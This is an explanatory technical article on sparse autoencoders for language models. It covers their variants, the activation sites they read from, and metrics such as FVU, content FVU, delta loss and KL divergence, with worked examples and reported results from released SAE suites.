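# Sparsity and fidelity of sparse autoencoders across the layers and activation sites of language models

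## Sparse autoencoders and the three places they are attached

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector from inside the model and approximates it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as the colour red or words of praise. The approximation is rarely exact, and it usually gets worse when the sum is limited to fewer directions. How much worse depends on which vector the SAE reconstructs and which layer of the model it comes from.

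Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a technique in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computation. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the technique back to sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing. Older sparse coding methods usually ran a separate optimisation to find the weights for each input, which does not scale to modern language models. An SAE instead learns an encoder that predicts the weights in one pass.

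### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each stage of the model computes an activation vector, a list of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it to the next stage. Geometrically, the vector is an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

Reading such a vector one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explored one explanation, that networks store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the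 time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces make this much easier. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This does little harm if features are rarely active together.

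Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that neurons with several meanings can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, and that SAE-like methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. But the case for SAEs does not rest entirely on superposition, because a sparse, faithful and readable description of an activation would be useful whatever the reason such a description exists.

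### Encoding, decoding and the loss

An SAE consists of two functions. The encoder maps an activation vector **x** with *n* entries to a much longer vector **f** with *M* entries, and the decoder maps **f** back to an approximation **x̂** of the original:

**f**(**x**) = σ(W_enc **x** + b_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **f**(**x**) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of **f** to zero and leaves none negative. Each of the *M* hidden units is called a latent, and *M* is the SAE's width. A latent's column in W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs with between about 16,400 and about a million latents, which Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 language models. The paper uses "latent" for what the SAE learns and "feature"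 for the concept that the model supposedly represents, because the two may not coincide.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ S(**f**(**x**))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S, weighted by the coefficient λ, that grows as more latents become active. L0, the standard measure of sparsity, is the number of non-zero entries in **f**, averaged over tokens.

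For example, suppose the offsets are zero and the dictionary has three latents, one along each axis. With one latent active, the best reconstruction of the vector **x** = (4, 3, 2) is (4, 0, 0), and the squared error is 3² + 2² = 13. A second active latent reduces the error to 4, and a third reduces it to zero. Adding a fourth latent to the dictionary along (0.6, 0.8, 0), between the first two axes, lowers the error with one or two latents active because it is closer to the direction of **x** than any axis is.

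| Active latents | Best reconstruction, 3-latent dictionary | Squared error | Best reconstruction, 4-latent dictionary | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 29 | (0, 0, 0) | 29 |
| 1 | (4, 0, 0) | 13 | (2.88, 3.84, 0) | 5.96 |
| 2 | (4, 3, 0) | 4 | (2.88, 3.84, 2) | 1.96 |
| 3 | (4, 3, 2) | 0 | (4, 3, 2) | 0 |

In the three-latent dictionary, λ determines how many latents are active. Suppose S counts active latents, so each one adds λ to the loss. The first latent removes 16 units of squared error, the second 9 and the third 4. Using a latent lowers the loss only if it removes more than λ units of error. At λ = 10 only the first does, at λ = 5 the first two do, and at λ = 1 all three do.

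### How the variants enforce sparsity

In practice, S cannot be a count without additional techniques. A count stays flat under small changes to the weights and then jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The main SAE designs differ in how they address this problem.

The original design uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values. L1 has a usable gradient, but it penalizes a latent's size as well as its presence. In the toy example with three latents and λ = 5, the loss is lowest when the latent values are 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Penalizing the number of active latents instead would select the same two latents, but with a squared error of 4 rather than 16.5. This bias toward smaller values is called shrinkage. Training could also lower the L1 penalty without changing anything else by halving every latent value and doubling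 the decoder columns, so designers usually hold each decoder column to unit length.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) introduced Gated SAEs, whose encoder uses one computation to determine which latents are active and another to estimate their magnitudes. The L1 penalty applies only to the first computation.

TopK SAEs, described in the OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), drop the penalty. The encoder keeps the *k* largest latents for each token and zeroes the rest, so the designer sets L0 directly. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, follows this approach.

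A fixed *k* gives an uninformative token as many latents as a complicated one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relax this rule by keeping the largest latent values across a batch of tokens, an average of *k* per token. Suppose *k* is 2 and a batch has two tokens: the toy vector, with latent values 4, 3 and 2, and another with values 1, 0.5 and 0. The four largest values are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. In their trained SAE, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so a token's latents no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

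JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent from the start. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so thresholds of 2.5 would turn (4, 3, 2) into (4, 3, 0) with no shrinkage. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) penalises the number of active latents directly and trains the thresholds with an estimate of the missing gradient. Gemma Scope uses this design.

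### The curve and its two bad ends

For a given training method and width, more sparsity typically means less fidelity. To measure this trade-off, Lieberum and colleagues fix the width, train several SAEs with different values of λ, and plot the fidelity of each against its L0. Changing λ only moves an SAE along the resulting sparsity-fidelity curve, while a better design or a greater width shifts the whole curve. The two error columns in the table above each give a small curve of this kind, and the larger dictionary's curve never lies above the smaller one's.

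Neither end of the curve works well. At the sparse end, the reconstruction omits much of the vector. Any analysis of the latents therefore excludes the omitted part, and a model that continues from the reconstruction tends to predict text less well.

The dense end has the opposite problem. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the dimension of the vector. In the toy example, with three axis latents active, **f** is just a copy of **x**, so the error is zero but **f** adds no information about what the vector means. One of their SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, had 2,048 latents with 512 active on every token. The average latent was therefore active on a quarter of all tokens, which makes it unlikely to represent a specific concept.

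An SAE can also get a perfect score without learning anything. If the toy dictionary had one more latent pointing exactly along (4, 3, 2), that latent alone would give zero error. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could assign a latent to every possible direction and reconstruct everything perfectly, yet have no structure. Such an SAE would be a lookup table, so low error at low L0 is a good sign only when the width is also reasonable, and even then it does not prove that the latents mean anything.

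### One transformer block, three sites

Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with the same layout. Gemma 2 has 26 blocks in its 2B version and 42 in its 9B version (the labels give the approximate number of parameters, in billions). Running through the whole stack is the residual stream, one vector per token, which starts as an encoding of the token itself. Each block adds to it twice:

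**h′** = **h** + Attention(**h**)

**h_next** = **h′** + MLP(**h′**)

Attention moves information between tokens. Several heads work in parallel, each computing a weighted mix of information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately, passing its vector through a wide hidden layer of neurons and back down to the width of the residual stream. Attention and the MLP only add to the stream, so after any block it equals the original token encoding plus every attention and MLP contribution so far.

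SAE researchers take their vectors from three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The names sound more exact than they are, so the precise tap points matter. Gemma 2 also has a step called RMSNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, at the start and the end of both the attention layer and the MLP. With the taps of Gemma Scope marked, one block runs as follows:

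1. RMSNorm rescales a copy of the residual stream, and the attention heads read that copy.
2. Each head produces its own output vector. Gemma Scope joins these end to end into one long vector and trains a single SAE on it. This is the attention output site.
3. The output matrix W_O maps the long vector to the width of the residual stream, a second RMSNorm rescales the result, and the block adds it to the stream.
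4. RMSNorm rescales a copy of the updated stream, and the MLP processes it.
5. Another RMSNorm rescales what comes out. This is the MLP output site, and the block adds exactly this vector to the stream.
6. The stream as it stands after that addition is the residual stream site.

The three vectors therefore contain different things. The MLP vector is one layer's contribution to the residual stream in its final form. The attention vector is one layer's contribution before W_O and a normalisation are applied, so any reconstruction error passes through both before it reaches the stream. The residual vector contains everything the layers so far have written to the stream.

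Gemma Scope covers all three sites at every layer of the 2B and 9B models and numbers layers from zero, so "layer 12" is the thirteenth block. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three sites in the newer Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues train only on the residual stream, at a single layer of each model (layer 8 in GPT-2 small and five-sixths of the way through GPT-4). The paper that introduced Gated SAEs uses the three usual sites in two of its models, but in a one-layer model it reconstructs the hidden neurons inside the MLP, before they are mapped back to the residual stream. These hidden neurons and the MLP's output could both be labelled "MLP", but results for the two are not directly comparable.

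A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it predicts a different vector from the one it takes as input. The Gemma Scope transcoder takes the MLP's input, just after the RMSNorm in step 4, and predicts the MLP's output, so it has to approximate the layer's computation as well as represent the result.

The norms of raw activations also differ between layers and sites, by up to several orders of magnitude according to Lieberum and colleagues. This changes the scale of the squared error and therefore the effect of a given λ. During training, they divide the activations by a fixed number so that the average squared length is one. Without a correction like this, the same squared error could mean a near-perfect reconstruction at one site and a useless one at another.

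## Measuring reconstruction error in the activations

A squared error means little until it is set against the size of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by a baseline before they report it. Several baselines are in use, and they can give very different scores for the same SAE. A small example is enough to define the usual scores. It has four tokens with two-dimensional activations, and the squared error is exactly 1 on every token:

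| Token | Activation **x** | Reconstruction **x̂** | Squared error | Squared distance of **x** from the mean | Cosine of **x** and **x̂** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 3) | (5, 3) | 1 | 9 | 0.997 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | 1 | 9 | 1.000 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (3, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 4 | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.981 |

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² over tokens, which is 1 here. (Some code also divides by the number of coordinates, which would make it 0.5.)

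The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the MSE by the error of a trivial competitor that predicts the mean activation **x̄** for every token:

FVU = E‖**x** − **x̂**‖² / E‖**x** − **x̄**‖²

E stands for the average over tokens. The mean activation in the table is (3, 3) and the average squared distance from it is 5, so the FVU is 0.2. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 minus the FVU, or 0.8. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0. An SAE that does only as well as the constant guess has an FVU of 1, and one that does worse has an FVU above 1, with no upper limit.

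Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between **x** and **x̂**, averaged over tokens. It is 0.992 here, which looks much better than an FVE of 0.8. One reason is that cosine similarity ignores length, so token 2 gets a perfect score even though its reconstruction is a third too short. The other is that it measures angles from the origin rather than from the mean. All four activations point in similar directions, so reconstructing every token as the mean, (3, 3), would give a cosine similarity of 0.91 but an FVE of zero.

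### Different formulas under one name

Papers use the terms FVU and "explained variance" for several formulas. On the four tokens above they give:

| Formula | Calculation | Unexplained | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error over squared norm, with no mean subtracted | 4 / 92 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Variance of the errors over variance of the activations | 2 / 20 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Squared error over squared distance from the mean | 4 / 20 | 0.20 | 80% |
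| Average of each token's own ratio | (1/9 + 1/9 + 1 + 1) / 4 | 0.56 | 44% |

Under the first formula, the SAE gets credit for reconstructing the mean, which a bias vector can do without any latents. The second formula, from *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), uses the variance of the error in each dimension as its numerator. An error that is the same on every token has no variance, so this formula ignores any constant offset. In the example, the average error is (0.5, 0.5), and ignoring it halves the score. The third formula is the definition given above, which Lieberum and colleagues use for Gemma Scope.

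The fourth gives every token the same weight, so tokens close to the mean count for much more than they do in the third, because even a small error is a large relative error for them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) averages one ratio per datapoint, and *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) also computes FVE per token before aggregating, following the benchmark suite SAEBench. Two papers' explained variance may therefore differ by ten points only because they calculate it differently.

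### Reconstructions that are too short

All four reconstructions in the example are shorter than the activations, which is consistent with shrinkage under an L1 penalty. With this penalty, a latent that points exactly along an activation of length *a* has the value *a* − λ/2 instead of *a*.

In the Gated SAE paper of 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with a number they called the relative reconstruction bias, γ. Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the smallest squared error that any common rescaling can achieve, and the solution is

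γ = E‖**x̂**‖² / E[**x̂** · **x**]

An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and shrinkage brings γ below 1. In the four-token example, γ is 64/76, or about 0.84, and dividing the reconstructions by it cuts the total squared error from 4 to 1.75. Comparing the lengths of the reconstructions and activations would be a poor substitute for γ, because an imperfect SAE gives short reconstructions even without shrinkage. When γ = 1, the mean squared length of the reconstructions is less than that of the activations by exactly the MSE.

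Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that γ was close to 1 for Gated SAEs. For SAEs with the ordinary L1 penalty, it was below 1 and fell as λ increased. To test how much of the Gated SAE's advantage came from avoiding this shrinkage, they froze the encoder and decoder directions of an ordinary SAE and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap with the Gated SAE, so the L1 penalty had apparently also made the ordinary SAE learn worse directions. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs don't penalize magnitudes, so γ is now mostly of historical interest.

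### Activations of different sizes

If the four activations and their reconstructions were all ten times longer, the MSE would be 100 instead of 1, but the FVU and cosine similarity would stay the same. The FVU and cosine similarity, unlike the MSE, can therefore be compared between sites with very different norms.

The scale of the activations also affects training. If the vector (4, 3, 2) in the earlier three-latent example were ten times longer, λ would have to rise from 5 to 500 to keep the same balance between error and sparsity. With an L1 penalty, λ would only have to rise to 50, because the latent values grow as well. The LessWrong post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* describes this problem in GPT-2 small, where residual-stream norms vary between layers, so one L1 coefficient does not have the same effect in each.

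Lieberum and colleagues divide the activations by a fixed scalar that brings their mean squared norm to one. This makes λ transfer more reliably between layers and sites, as well as the bandwidth, a setting that controls the gradient estimate for JumpReLU thresholds, and they could use a bandwidth of 0.001 in every run. After training, they fold the scalar into the SAE's weights so that users can feed in raw activations. But the scalar is the same for every token at a site, so a token whose activation is a thousand times longer than the others is still a thousand times longer after scaling.

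### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found such tokens in most of the language models it examined. The paper loosely defines a massive activation as a single value that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In a middle layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest value in the residual stream was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. For a short text, one layer of LLaMA2-7B produced about 40,000 values, of which at most four were massive.

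Massive activations also occur in predictable places. In LLaMA2-7B they were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. GPT-2 had them only on the first token. Other models, such as Mixtral-8x7B, also had them on further punctuation and on words like "and" and "of". Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace them to a single input channel of one feed-forward layer, whose position is fixed for each model. When that channel's value is extreme enough, the layer's output contains massive activations.

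Massive activations carry little information about the text, but the model fails without them. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) went to infinity. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity on WikiText at 5.47. In effect, these values are constants that the model stores on a few tokens, where they attract attention from other tokens.

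A value that hardly changes from text to text can dominate the variance if it appears on only a few tokens, because variance is taken over tokens. Suppose the four activations in the example have a third coordinate of zero, and a fifth token has the activation (3, 3, 100). The SAE reconstructs the fifth token perfectly and the others as before. The total squared error is still 4, but the total squared distance from the mean rises from 20 to 8,020. The FVU falls from 0.2 to 0.0005, so the SAE now explains 99.95% of the variance. Averaging each token's ratio of squared error to squared distance from the mean gives 0.002, which is hardly more informative, because the fifth token has moved the mean to (3, 3, 20), far from the other four.

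### Content FVU

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, propose to measure the error outside the dominant direction. They find the first principal component (PC1), the direction **v**₁ along which the centred activations vary most, and remove it from both the error and the activation. Writing P⊥ for the operation that deletes the part of a vector along **v**₁:

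content FVU = E‖P⊥(**x** − **x̂**)‖² / E‖P⊥(**x** − **x̄**)‖²

In the five-token example, PC1 is the third axis. Deleting it leaves an error of 4 and a variance of 20, so the content FVU is again 0.2.

Ordinary FVU is a weighted average of the two parts. If *w*₁ is the share of variance along PC1,

total FVU = *w*₁ × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − *w*₁) × (content FVU)

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term vanishes and content FVU is total FVU multiplied by 1/(1 − *w*₁). In the example, *w*₁ is 8,000/8,020, so content FVU is 401 times total FVU.

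Delisle and Tan tested this on ten language models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream after the middle block, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE had 64 active latents and was four times as wide as the activation. Error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total error. In the nine models for which they report the comparison, the factor 1/(1 − *w*₁) predicted the ratio of content to total FVU to within 0.2%.

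The correction changes the models' ranking. Qwen-2.5-7B had the lowest total FVU of the nine models, at 0.0004, but the highest content FVU, at 0.33. Gemma-2-9B had the highest total FVU, at 0.067, but its content FVU of 0.22 was in the middle of the range. GPT-2 had a total FVU of 0.004 and a content FVU of 0.14. Differences in explained variance between these SAEs would therefore mostly reflect how dominant PC1 is in each model.

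PC1 also takes up capacity. On tokens with very large norms in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents had a noticeable component along PC1. A single latent pointing along PC1 would be enough, but TopK training does not favor that solution. The SAE can also use two latents that tilt away from PC1 by an angle θ on opposite sides, so that their sideways components cancel. To reconstruct a length *a*, the two latents need a combined value of *a*/cos θ instead of *a*, but TopK does not penalize larger values. There are infinitely many such arrangements, and each training run produces a different one.

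When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another training run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. A latent's importance here is the increase in the model's prediction loss when the latent is set to zero. L0 and content FVU changed by less than 1%. So a modest amount of the penalty that causes shrinkage can determine which latents represent PC1. But a suitable coefficient depends on the training setup. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with different training controls, the same coefficient reduced L0 to 0.05 and raised content FVU to 1.

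Their preferred remedy is to remove PC1 before training and have its coefficient bypass the SAE as one extra number. This reduced content FVU by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other eight models. Part of that gain comes from the extra number. When the SAE used 63 latents, so that the total including the PC1 coefficient stayed at 64, Qwen-2.5-7B kept nearly all of its improvement and three other models kept between two-thirds and four-fifths of theirs.

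Content FVU has two weaknesses. It counts everything outside PC1 as content, but where PC1 holds 5% of the variance, PC1 may well be ordinary content too. Removing PC1 also does not remove the influence of large-norm tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the average squared error outside PC1 was 21,004 on large-norm tokens and 1,167 on the rest. Large-norm tokens were under 2% of the total but accounted for about a quarter of the remaining error.

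### Total and content FVU in 44 released SAEs

Delisle and Tan also computed both scores for 44 publicly released SAEs: 24 from Gemma Scope, 12 from Gemma Scope 2, six from Llama Scope and two of OpenAI's for GPT-2. They used Wikipedia text in contexts of up to 128 tokens. A selection, with layers numbered from zero:

| Release | Model and layer | Width | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
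| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 16k | 38.3 | 0.2255 | 0.2381 | 1.06 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | 16k | 113.9 | 0.2277 | 0.2364 | 1.04 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 16k | 127.2 | 0.1813 | 0.2819 | 1.56 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, layer 35 | 16k | 121.9 | 0.2506 | 0.2631 | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 16k | 58.2 | 0.0612 | 0.1296 | 2.12 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 16k | 61.2 | 0.1241 | 0.2735 | 2.20 |
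| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 22 | 16k | 61.9 | 0.2005 | 0.2727 | 1.36 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 32k | 32.0 | 0.3707 | 0.3783 | 1.02 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 32k | 32.0 | 0.1767 | 0.1824 | 1.03 |

For Llama Scope, OpenAI's SAEs and most of Gemma Scope, the correction is small, with median ratios between 1.02 and 1.05. For Gemma Scope 2 the median is 2.1, so content error is about twice the total FVU. However, all 12 Gemma Scope 2 SAEs are for the 1B model, and the ratio could differ in the larger models.

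The Gemma Scope median doesn't show how much the ratio varies between layers. Eight of the 24 SAEs have ratios of about 1.25 or 1.56, and all eight are from the middle layers, layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 21 of the 9B model. Within a layer, the ratio is almost the same for every width and L0, since it depends mainly on PC1's share of the variance. The correction therefore multiplies every FVU on a layer's sparsity-fidelity curve by nearly the same factor, and the SAEs keep their order. It can change the order of SAEs from different layers, however. Among the three Gemma 2 9B rows, which have similar L0, layer 21 has the lowest total FVU but the highest content FVU.

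OpenAI's SAEs centre each token's activation and scale it to a standard length, so no activation can be much longer than another. Their ratio in the table is low because it was measured on these scaled activations. When Delisle and Tan measured the same GPT-2 dictionary on the original activations, the ratio was 10.9.

### Leaving tokens out

Extreme activations often occur at start, end and padding tokens. Lieberum and colleagues excluded all three when training and evaluating the Gemma Scope SAEs, and Delisle and Tan excluded them when scoring Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope.

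Excluding tokens helps more in some models than in others, depending on where their massive activations occur. When Delisle and Tan dropped the first token of each text, PC1's share of the variance in the middle layer fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, excluding special tokens reduced it from 77% to 15%. But it only fell from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, and it stayed above 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The Llama result also depends on the start-of-text marker. Without it, PC1 still had 91% of the variance after they dropped the first token.

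Context length has a similar effect, because first tokens make up a larger share of short contexts. Delisle and Tan scored one released SAE for Pythia-160M on all input tokens, using contexts of 128 tokens and of 2,049 tokens. Total FVU rose from 0.024 in the short contexts to 0.119 in the long ones, while content FVU fell only slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178.

Some developers filter activations by norm rather than by token type. The team behind Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs released in 2026, removed activations with extreme norms during training but did not publish the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried several cutoffs on its SAEs for Qwen3-8B. At layer 18, with 50 active latents, total FVU was 0.225 on all tokens and 0.329 after they removed the 0.8% with the largest norms. Total FVU was lower with the extreme tokens included, even though the SAE had never trained on them, because they added so much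 variance to the denominator. Content FVU on all tokens was 20.8, so the SAE's error outside PC1 was about 20 times that of a constant guess. Without the extreme tokens, content FVU was 0.337, close to the total FVU on the same tokens. At layer 7, doubling the number of active latents raised total FVU from 1.02 to 1.10 on all tokens but lowered it from 0.240 to 0.208 after filtering.

A score on filtered tokens doesn't measure how well the SAE reconstructs the tokens that were removed. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs without the highest-norm activations and compared them with standard ones. The two had similar content FVUs on ordinary tokens, 0.134 and 0.136. On all tokens, the filtered SAEs had a total FVU of 3.5, compared with 0.004 for the standard ones. Anyone who puts a filtered SAE's reconstructions back into the model therefore has to keep the original activations for the extreme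 tokens, or the model loses the constants it depends on.

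## Measuring the damage to the model's predictions

A reconstruction error affects a language model's output only through the layers after it. Researchers measure this effect by replacing the activation with its SAE reconstruction as the model runs, which is called splicing, and comparing the model's predictions with and without the replacement.

### The splicing procedure

The usual measure of prediction quality is cross-entropy loss. At each token the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1/10 gives 2.30. To test one SAE, an evaluator does the following:

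1. Run the unmodified ("clean") model on a sequence and record the loss at every token.
2. Run the model again on the same sequence, up to the SAE's site.
3. Encode and decode the activation **x** at each token, and put the reconstruction **x̂** in its place.
4. Run the remaining layers on the changed activations and record the loss at every token again.
5. At each token, subtract the clean loss from the new one.
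6. Average the differences over all tokens, except masked ones such as padding and start-of-text markers.

The result is the delta loss:

delta loss = E[ℓ_SAE − ℓ_clean]

Here ℓ is the loss at one token and E is the average over unmasked tokens. Lieberum and colleagues used delta loss as their main measure of fidelity for Gemma Scope and computed it on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens before masking. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same procedure in their paper on JumpReLU SAEs. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) uses 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 410,000 tokens.

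Masking a token in step 6 removes its loss from the average, but the model still processes the token. If step 3 replaces a massive activation on the first token with a poor reconstruction, later tokens still attend to that position, and their losses are included in the average.

### Sampling noise

Some tokens are nearly certain and others are close to unpredictable, so the loss varies widely from token to token. If its standard deviation is 3, the average over 2.1 million independent tokens has a standard error of 3/√2,100,000, or about 0.002. If an evaluator ran the clean model on one sample of text and the spliced model on another, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.003. That would be too imprecise for measuring the delta losses of MLP and attention SAEs, which are often around 0.01 and sometimes below 0.003.

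Steps 1 and 4 use the same text, which removes most of the noise. A surname that nobody could have guessed has a high loss in both runs, and the subtraction cancels it. If the two losses have the same standard deviation *s* and a correlation ρ, their difference has a standard deviation of

*s* √(2(1 − ρ))

With *s* = 3 and ρ = 0.99, this is 0.42, and the standard error of the delta loss falls to 0.0003, a tenth of its unpaired value. The real error is probably somewhat larger, because tokens in the same sequence are not independent. Averaging the differences within each sequence and treating each sequence as one observation would give a more cautious estimate.

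Even with pairing, estimates are noisy if the evaluator divides the data too finely. At any single position, 2,048 sequences provide only 2,048 tokens, and the standard error in the example rises to 0.009. When Lieberum and colleagues plotted delta loss by position, the results were too noisy to measure the effect of position reliably. They saw signs that delta loss is slightly lower on the first few tokens, particularly for the residual stream. If that is right, measured delta loss will be slightly lower in evaluations with short contexts than in those with long ones.

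### Delta loss and KL divergence

Delta loss depends on only one probability per token, the one for the word that actually came next. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the model's whole output distribution before and after splicing. If *p* is the clean distribution over next tokens and *q* the spliced one,

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The evaluator then averages over tokens, as for delta loss.

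Suppose a model has to continue "She ordered a cup of", and only three words are possible:

| Next word | Clean probability | Spliced probability | Change in loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.405 |
| cocoa | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 |

If the text continues with "tea", delta loss is zero at this token even though the model's predictions have changed. If it continues with "cocoa", splicing seems to have improved the model. The KL divergence is 0.3 × 0.405 − 0.2 × 0.405, or 0.041, whichever word comes next.

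The same calculation gives the relation between the two measures. KL divergence is the delta loss one would expect if the next word were a random draw from the clean model's own predictions. Real text follows some other distribution, *r*, and the expected delta loss is

KL(*r* ‖ *q*) − KL(*r* ‖ *p*)

Delta loss is negative whenever the spliced model predicts the real text better than the clean model does. Splicing can therefore change many predictions and still leave delta loss near zero, if the changes help on some tokens and hurt on others. KL divergence can't cancel in this way, because it is never negative and is zero only when the two models' distributions are identical.

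KL divergence should also be less noisy, since it does not depend on which word comes next. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It compares the spread of scores between four SAE designs with the jitter between checkpoints. This signal-to-noise ratio was 10.4 for SAEBench's KL score and 8.4 for its cross-entropy score, both lower than the 14.2 for mean squared error and explained variance.

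But a KL value doesn't show what kind of change took place. Suppose splicing moves 4% of the probability to a word that the clean model considers almost impossible, such as "gravel", and reduces all the others in proportion. The KL divergence is −ln 0.96, which is also 0.041. For someone who wants to use the spliced model, an occasional "gravel" may be much worse than a slight preference for cocoa. KL divergence also treats the clean model as the standard even where the clean model is wrong, which suits a researcher who wants to explain that model, errors included. (Some researchers train SAEs on KL divergence as well as testing them with it.)

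Both measures depend on the text used for the evaluation. On subsets of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, Lieberum and colleagues found the lowest delta loss on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and the highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They suspect the SAEs did badly on Europarl because they were trained mostly on English text. Delta loss on general web text is therefore weak evidence of how well an SAE will do on very different text, such as legal documents in Finnish.

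Features that rarely affect the next token also contribute little to either measure. Lieberum and colleagues tested SAEs on text written by the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. SAEs trained on the base model increased the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the tuned model, but they compared less well on FVU. The paper suggests that this may be because tuning adds some chat-specific features that have little influence on next-token prediction. If so, an SAE could omit these features with almost no effect on delta loss, even though they may be the ones a researcher is looking for.

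A more basic limitation is that an SAE can score well without learning much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoder directions stay frozen at random values. The frozen versions were only modestly worse on cross-entropy and KL divergence. Versions whose decoders could move slightly from their starting values matched or sometimes outperformed fully trained ReLU SAEs.

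### Loss recovered

It is hard to say whether a delta loss of 0.01 is good without knowing how much the site matters to the model. Loss recovered supplies a worst case by ablating the site, which means replacing its activation with a constant:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_clean) / (L_ablated − L_clean)

L is the average loss in each condition. The numerator is the delta loss, and the denominator is the damage from ablation. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that does as much damage as ablation scores 0%.

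The constant is usually zero, but it can also be the mean activation, which is the baseline for FVU. As with the formulas for explained variance, the choice matters because an SAE that only reproduces the mean usually gets some credit under zero ablation but none under mean ablation. Mean ablation is therefore the stricter test wherever the mean is a better substitute than zero.

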